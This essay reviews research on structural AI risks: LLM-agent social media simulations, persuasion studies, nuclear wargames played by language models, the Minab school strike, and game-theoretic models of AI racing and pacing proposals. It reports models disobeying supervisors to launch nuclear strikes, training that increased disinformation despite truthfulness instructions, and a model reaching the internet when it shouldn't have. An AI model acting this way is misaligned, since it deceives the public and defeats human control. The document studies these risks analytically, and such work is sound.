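Changing the algorithm may not be enough if users divide themselves politically. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a biography based on a real American survey respondent. Users could post, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of follows were between users on the same side of politics, and the top tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users got slightly more attention, though the correlation was only about 0.1, where 1 is perfect.

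Larooij and Törnberg describe this as happening without a recommendation algorithm, but half of each user's timeline in the basic version was popular posts from strangers. Their version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. Attention was much more equal in that version, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed their own side just as much, and extreme users gained a greater advantage. Five other changes helped little. Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts mixed the two sides the most, but about 87 per cent of follows were still within one side.

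Language models may exaggerate how closely people stick to their party, so the size of the split means little. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives some reason to trust the direction of such results. In its simulation of 13,835 AI users, adding verified news to feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study with people. But engagement with news is a much simpler outcome than who follows whom.

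If Larooij and Törnberg are right, ordinary choices about whom to follow and what to repost cause part of the harm, and no improvement to the ranking AI would remove that part.

### When AI writes the posts

AI can also write what competes for attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over audiences in sales, elections and social media. A model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked new messages for harmful behaviour, with these results:

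| Share of messages with the behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in a campaign message | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign message | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a social media post | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in a post | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

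In El and Zou's most striking result, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, a 188.6 per cent increase. Llama's posts became more truthful and won more often, so winning an audience doesn't always require lying. Still, the models did worse after training in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both versions of the training, despite instructions to stay truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

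This is some of the best evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that competition can favour less scrupulous AI. It doesn't show that the false statements themselves won over the audience, because the training changed style and emphasis too. A developer could also score messages for accuracy during training, but a campaign that did so might lose votes to one that didn't.

Whether this matters depends on how easily AI changes minds, and it is very good at this in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved opinions on British policies 4.6 points further than champion debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a person's speed and message length, so it seems to come from supplying more information faster.

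That information does not have to be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that language models could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

However, people in these experiments had agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. Some of the 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that secretly argued against the participant's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment covered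 only one policy, and even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if a popular chatbot pushed everyone the same way. But the result suggests that chatbots have few chances to persuade people who use them for other things.

Campaigns have had the same difficulty. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million AI-assisted texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or just over 1 per cent (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Such advertisements showed two Democrats mocking 9/11 and defacing a Bible, and both candidates won. Nobody can say how they would have done without the advertisements, but the results give no sign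 of a powerful effect.

Hidden persuasion may work better when people care less about the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers picked an e-book with help from a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote certain titles. About 61 per cent chose a promoted book, and fewer than one in five noticed the bias.

### From worse feeds to catastrophe

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, AI might weaken people's influence over culture as well as over the economy and the state. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers the loss of influence over culture the most dangerous part, because culture shapes what people want, so they may not notice that they have lost anything. He also writes that recommendation algorithms have already proved able to radicalise politics and shift election outcomes.

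The experiments don't justify that much confidence. They found that feelings about opponents changed by a few degrees or not at all, and they didn't measure election results. People also noticed what was happening. Twitter users said they didn't want the political tweets the algorithm chose for them, and Facebook users complained about their feeds within months of the 2018 change.

They had no way to change the ranking for everyone, which only the company could do. Facebook kept that power throughout, so this was not a loss of control over AI. It used the power slowly, and only where the harm to its business seemed acceptable. That supports the weaker claim that AI can harm the public while doing what its owner wants, and that the owner may let the harm continue after learning of it.

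The effect could still be larger, because nobody has properly measured how ranking changes what publishers and parties produce. A platform could test this by changing its ranking for whole regions or countries for a year or more and letting independent researchers compare what people there wrote as well as what they felt. Only the platforms can run such a test, and as Larooij and Törnberg point out, they have been giving researchers less access to their data.

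## Military use of AI and unintended escalation

Nobody can stop two armies the way an exchange can halt trading for every firm or Facebook could change its ranking for every publisher at once, so rival governments would have to stop an unwanted war themselves. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI can influence what those people see, which options they consider and how long they have to choose.

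### Four ways AI could escalate a crisis

Automated defences can respond to an attack faster than leaders can consult one another. If two rivals' systems each take ten seconds to respond, and their leaders need ten minutes to get on the phone, the systems could make 60 moves before the leaders speak. Writers who worry about such rapid escalation call it a "flash war", after the flash crash. It could happen even if every system worked as instructed.

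A government may dislike this speed and adopt it anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "machine speed". If both sides reason this way, a false rumour that one has adopted such weapons could be enough to make the other adopt them.

Speed could also widen a smaller war. According to Kempkey and colleagues, no Cold War proxy conflict grew into a great-power war. They credit direct communication, decisions that took hours, nuclear limits that both sides recognised, and local allies independent enough for a great power to restrain or disown. They think AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk of such escalation by weakening these protections. Even a slight weakening could matter. For example, if governments now calmed 98 of every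 100 dangerous crises, calming only 96 would double the number of wars.

The more accurately AI tracks missiles and submarines, the more attractive it becomes to strike first, and this doesn't require a malfunction either. Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts its losses at 100 if its rival attacks first, 60 if it attacks first itself, and zero if there is peace. Attacking then looks better only if the government thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. If AI helped it find and destroy more of the rival's missiles, its losses from attacking first might fall to 30, and the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The rival would see this and have more reason to attack first itself.

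The tracking may raise the risk of nuclear war even if it doesn't work. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes experts, convened by the research institute RAND, who feared that AI could convince states that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. The RAND paper that followed lists states' beliefs about what AI can do as a separate influence on deterrence, whether or not the capability exists.

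Governments might also misread automated actions as deliberate ones. If an unmanned boat sinks a ship, the other side cannot see whether anyone ordered the sinking. The boat may have malfunctioned, or it may have correctly applied its standing orders in a situation its commanders never foresaw. Faulty AI makes such misreadings more likely, but they can also happen when the AI works correctly.

Finally, staff may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer correctly judged it a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018). James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argues that AI decision aids would be destabilising because they would replace this kind of critical thinking and intuition. The Soviet system was faulty, but people can also defer to software that works properly on wrong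 information, so this mechanism requires an error, though not necessarily in the AI.

### Early simulations

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. Players gave their systems more or less autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. The report concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. The report was exploratory, so it shows that players could escalate unintentionally but not how likely this is.

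In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues used language models instead of people in a wargame. Eight agents each ran a fictional nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, running each combination ten times. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

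All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose most, from about 10 to 26 in a neutral situation where no one had attacked anyone. A high score doesn't always mean violence, because posturing also adds points. GPT-4 averaged about 10 in the same situation with no violent actions.

In the neutral situation, 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear. Because eight nations took hundreds of actions in each run, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions a fortnight. The share was 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Rivera and colleagues had given some of the nations conflicting goals and described the study as a proof of concept. They also noted that people tend to be more cautious in similar games.

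A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper from June 2026. Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Disobeying orders is a failure of alignment, so those launches are little evidence of what obedient systems would do.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

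In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. In 95 per cent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities.

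| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening an all-out nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every open-ended game against another model. When the game had a fixed end, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

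Two of the three all-out nuclear wars were accidents. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side that made the move learned that this was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an all-out attack. Accidents of some kind occurred in 86 per cent of games. A high rate is expected, because with a 10 per cent risk each time, 13 nuclear-level actions have a 75 per cent chance of causing at least one accident.

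These are the clearest simulated examples of a catastrophe that neither player chose. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme action in both games, and Payne set the accident rate. The result shows how little room for error remains once two sides are threatening or using nuclear weapons, but not how likely such an accident is in reality.

The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

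Jensen and colleagues tested models with single questions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by country and wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

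GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, but GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent. Its behaviour there therefore probably depended heavily on the rules, the deadlines and the rival's moves, and not just on a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons.

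Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An officer who asked only once could not detect this inconsistency. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models faced the same crisis after the same history, with only the language changed. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

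### Comparing models with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison of AI models with experts. In the study, 214 people with national security experience formed 48 teams to advise an American president during a simulated crisis near Taiwan. Halfway through the scenario, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis.

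GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9 actions respectively. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models were poor at simulating people with differing views.

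*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with American graduate students in four simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both the students and the models took more severe actions in the second round, and severity rose most for Gemini and Claude. AI models are therefore not alone in escalating as a crisis continues, though students are not a reliable guide to what experienced commanders would do.

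A simulation can show that a chain of events is possible and which changes in the situation make it more likely, but not how often real commanders would behave that way. Players know that nobody will die, and they seldom have to live with the result. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a real crisis often need to imagine how their opponent feels, or to slow events down until people are calmer. Simulations with fixed menus and turns leave little room for either.

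None of these comparisons measured how an AI's advice changes a commander's decision. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying this, and it is the experiment most relevant to deference. Until someone runs it, a model's aggressive recommendation is evidence only of the advice a commander might receive.

### The strike on Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has provided evidence from real operations. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Staff in past conflicts spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike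 casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for striking them.

On the first day, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The site was entered into Maven under its old description, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

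Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described several failures to reporters, without giving their names:

- The intelligence was years out of date.
- The government had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets.
- The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.
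- Some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information.

The officials couldn't say whether a review by the civilian harm team would have caught the mistake. Military Times reports that former military officials who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed people rather than AI.

Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. According to a person familiar with the work, the company has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, also said that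 people keep final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. A United Nations fact-finding mission has published a report that found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

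The public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused the strike. The wrong description was in the database before Maven used it, and planners working without AI might have repeated the error. The officials' account gives some support to the worry about deference, because staff who expect software to catch mistakes have less reason to look for them. But the officials are unnamed, the inquiry they describe is unpublished, and they may have reasons to stress some failures over others.

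The pace matters whatever part Maven played in this mistake. If each entry in a target list has a 99.5 per cent chance of being correct, a list of 100 has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one error, while a list of 1,000 will contain about five on average. An army that uses AI to plan ten times as many strikes needs ten times as much checking to keep the number of errors the same, but the Pentagon had reduced its checking staff.

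Minab is weaker evidence about unintended war. The United States and Israel chose to start the fighting, and nothing in these reports shows that the strike widened it. Iran did not pressure them to act quickly by using faster machines, although American planners did hope to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. This was mostly not a structural harm by the one-agent test, since a single government could have updated its database, kept its reviewers or taken longer.

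### Whether AI could make war less likely

Wars often start because governments misjudge each other, so better information might prevent some of them. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this case and objects that the warnings about "flash wars" rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. CSIS tested the idea in 2023 with 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience. All faced the same crisis with a nuclear rival, but only one group knew how advanced the rival's military AI was.

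The two groups didn't differ significantly in how they responded to the crisis. Most players in both combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, and those who knew less about the rival's AI made more effort to talk. But with about 15 players in a group, even a split of nine against six wouldn't have been statistically significant. The experiment is therefore some evidence that uncertainty about a rival's AI doesn't cause panic. It didn't test the effects of machine speed or deference, because the players deliberated at human speed and the experiment varied only what they knew about the rival's AI.

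CSIS also argues that AI trained on past crises would treat war as rare and wouldn't classify a few extra surveillance flights as an attack. Suppose a real attack happens on one day in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. Software that took this into account could encourage the caution the Soviet officer showed in 1983. It might also be slow to detect a real attack, and a government that feared this could set it to be less cautious.

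Whether AI calms or worsens a crisis depends partly on what it helps a government learn. Evidence that a rival's troops are only on exercise should calm a crisis, but knowing exactly where the rival's submarines are may tempt the government to attack and frighten the rival. The same satellites and software could provide both kinds of information. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to help with verification and crisis management, but they are unsure whether these uses will keep pace with the ones that increase tension.

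There are also reasons to doubt that countries are in an AI "arms race", in the sense of a contest that a lead in AI alone could decide. A RAND study of deterrence found that small improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive when deterrence fails, and that individual technologies usually enable such failures rather than cause them. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies combine to worsen older problems. This is a reason to study AI together with missiles, satellites and existing rivalries.

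In an arms race, each side builds up because the other does. Rivera and colleagues reported "arms-race dynamics" because their agents kept increasing their military strength, but they suspected that the models simply equated military spending with security. If so, the agents might have armed themselves whatever their neighbours did. Two governments may likewise buy military AI at the same time just because it has become useful. Kempkey and colleagues think real arms-race dynamics are already visible. To confirm this, researchers would need to show that one country speeds up its deployment or relaxes its testing after a rival does, and that it would have been more careful otherwise.

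## Why rivals who see the danger keep racing

A government may know that relaxing its safety testing is dangerous and still do it because a rival has. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how far such a contest could go. Shulman expects well-aligned AI to prevent most disasters of this kind, so at least one of the model's creators doesn't think the worst outcome is likely.

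### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

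Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. If both took every precaution, A would win with a score of −0.2 to B's −0.5, and there would be no risk of disaster. But B could then win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, so A has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. Each keeps responding to the other until A's safety reaches 0.3. A then scores 0.5, which B could match only by taking no precautions, and that would make a disaster certain.

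So A still wins, but now with a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and B has gained nothing. Both teams understood the danger, and A would gladly have kept its precautions if it could have relied on B to do the same.

With other numbers, B stops competing once the safety it could offer as the winner, *s* − lead, is worth no more to it than A's success, *s*(1 − *e*). Rearranging this gives

winner's safety = lead / enmity,

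up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, A could keep its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, A would take every precaution.

### More teams, more hostility and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to a case where capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

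| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility raises the risk because a team that hates losing will gamble more to avoid it. Extra teams raise the risk mainly by making the race closer. The average gap between the best and second-best teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

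Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has an even chance of beating a single rival. Cutting precautions slightly would improve that chance a little but make any victory more dangerous, so the team may prefer to stay careful. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a much stronger reason to cut precautions.

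Neither result holds in every case. In the two-team example, if B's capability turned out to be 0.2, A's lead would be 0.6 and the risk would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, so learning that a rival is weak can make a race safer. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything about one another are on average safer than teams that know only their own capability. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that saw no need to gamble.

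The percentages depend on the model's units, so they aren't forecasts. The model also has a single finish line, no regulator, and no way for the racers to make a deal. Its most useful result is the link between safety and the size of the lead. In 2026, a competitor in the real AI race made the same link when talking about China.

### When the team behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gain technical knowledge at an uncertain rate, so the one behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version improves its chance of coming first but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both.

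A race can be more dangerous when one state is slightly behind than when the rivals are level. A state that is far behind would lose even if it cut corners, and a state that doesn't much mind losing has little reason to cut them. In both cases, the danger grows if the laggard catches up. But a hostile state that is only slightly behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't understand because it can't win otherwise, and this may push the leader into taking risks too. Stafford and colleagues compare this state to a runner who can see the leaders but can reach them only by cutting a corner. In this case, the danger falls if the laggard draws level.

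Making the technology safer can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the powerful version of a system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the cautious version has a 2 per cent chance, and a moderately hostile state chooses the cautious one. If researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 10 per cent, and the state switches to it because it now seems safe enough, the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation, and find that it disappears once the technology is safe enough. A very hostile state would have used the powerful version from the start, so in that case the same research cuts the risk from 20 to 10 per cent.

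Better alignment may not solve the problem by itself, because partial progress could lead rivals to release systems they would otherwise have held back. This doesn't count against alignment research in general, because enough progress always helps in the model, and even small improvements are likely to help in the most hostile races, which are the most dangerous.

Stafford and colleagues begin with the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and kill everything on Earth. Later work found a flaw in his calculations, but the physicists remained worried until they tested the bomb in July 1945. They went ahead partly because they feared a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a rival may better explain why a project starts than why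 it continues.

### When restraint is stable

Racing isn't inevitable in either model. Whether states race depends on how bad coming second would be compared with a disaster. Suppose two states each value coming first safely at 100, a rival's safe success at 40 and a disaster at 0. A state that rushes will beat one that waits until the technology is safe, but rushing carries a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If both rush or both wait, each has an even chance of coming first.

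| | State B waits | State B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A waits** | A gets 70, B gets 70 | A gets 24, B gets 60 |
| **State A rushes** | A gets 60, B gets 24 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

In the earlier example of two firms, each firm did better by removing the checks, whatever the other did. Here, a state that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too, because waiting yields 70 and rushing yields 60. It rushes only because it fears that its rival will. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. With these numbers, each state should wait if it is more than about 64 per cent sure that the other will. Good evidence that the other side is keeping an agreement is therefore enough for each state to keep it too, without a world government to enforce it.

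But the trust game is fragile. If rushing carried only a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a state that rushed alone would get 80, which is better than 70, and the game would become a social dilemma. Making rushing safer would therefore raise the danger from zero to 20 per cent for rivals who had trusted each other. Greater hostility also turns the game into a social dilemma. If a rival's success were worth nothing, mutual waiting would be worth only 50, while rushing alone would still be worth 60. For trust to hold, a disaster must harm the winner too, as it already does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it must also be likely, and coming second must be tolerable.

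Leaders act on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent will rush, and a rival who knows this will rush too, even if the rival's own estimate is 40 per cent. Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that two governments could easily end up this far apart. Evidence that persuaded both governments the danger was high would do more to restrain them than a promise from either.

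A leader can also offer a rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because a laggard that broke it would lose access to the leader's knowledge. But when the prize for winning is large, whether a bargain is possible depends on how far ahead the leader is.

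Companies have another reason for restraint if customers and staff reward it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. His account is plausible, but he has a stake in it, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

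### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who can't trust each other might still be able to deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Because every state could expect this, none would make an all-out attempt to build such an AI. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

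The threat of sabotage could turn a dilemma back into a game of trust. In the version above where rushing alone is worth 80, suppose that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up with 30. It will then prefer to wait, which is worth 70, only if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-five chance of detecting and stopping the project.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat would be as clear as a nuclear one. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes intolerable, so a state might strike too late or attack a harmless project. A state would also have to attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. It would be attacking a nuclear-armed rival that had not yet harmed anyone, and might start the war it wanted to avoid. Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states would have these motives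 whether or not anyone wrote them down, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack.

Deterrence also requires rivals to see each other's progress, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Knowing what precautions a rival takes could reduce the danger. In the two-team example, A lowered its safety only because B might lower its own. If outside inspectors could prove that B would keep its precautions, A could keep all of its own too, however close the race was.

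### Limits the companies have proposed

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies said publicly that they would like to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google backed the idea the same day, according to an opinion column in Infobae, *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026).

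On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. They argue that shared standards would let AI progress continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, which closely fits the models of racing. But the proposal, as Infobae points out, contains no number or deadline, names no one to judge compliance, and gives governments no role.

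One possible yardstick for a developer's position in the race is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of writing. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki published these figures although they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge could make the race worse, but they also warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

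Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

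| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong goals. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of finished models, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

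Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could avoid using the letter Z. It would then predict ordinary text badly, and so comply with a limit on perplexity. They still think such a limit would be better than nothing.

Kaplan's disclosures also matter for deterrence. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a company can reach the frontier with so little computing, spies can't judge a project by the size of its data centre, and bombing the data centre would achieve less.

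### Acting alone, and acting together

OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back without an agreement. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them reached the internet when it shouldn't have, and says the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

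These examples count against the idea that nobody can risk being the first to slow down. The delays also lasted days or weeks, as one would expect if a leader can delay only as long as its lead lasts. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

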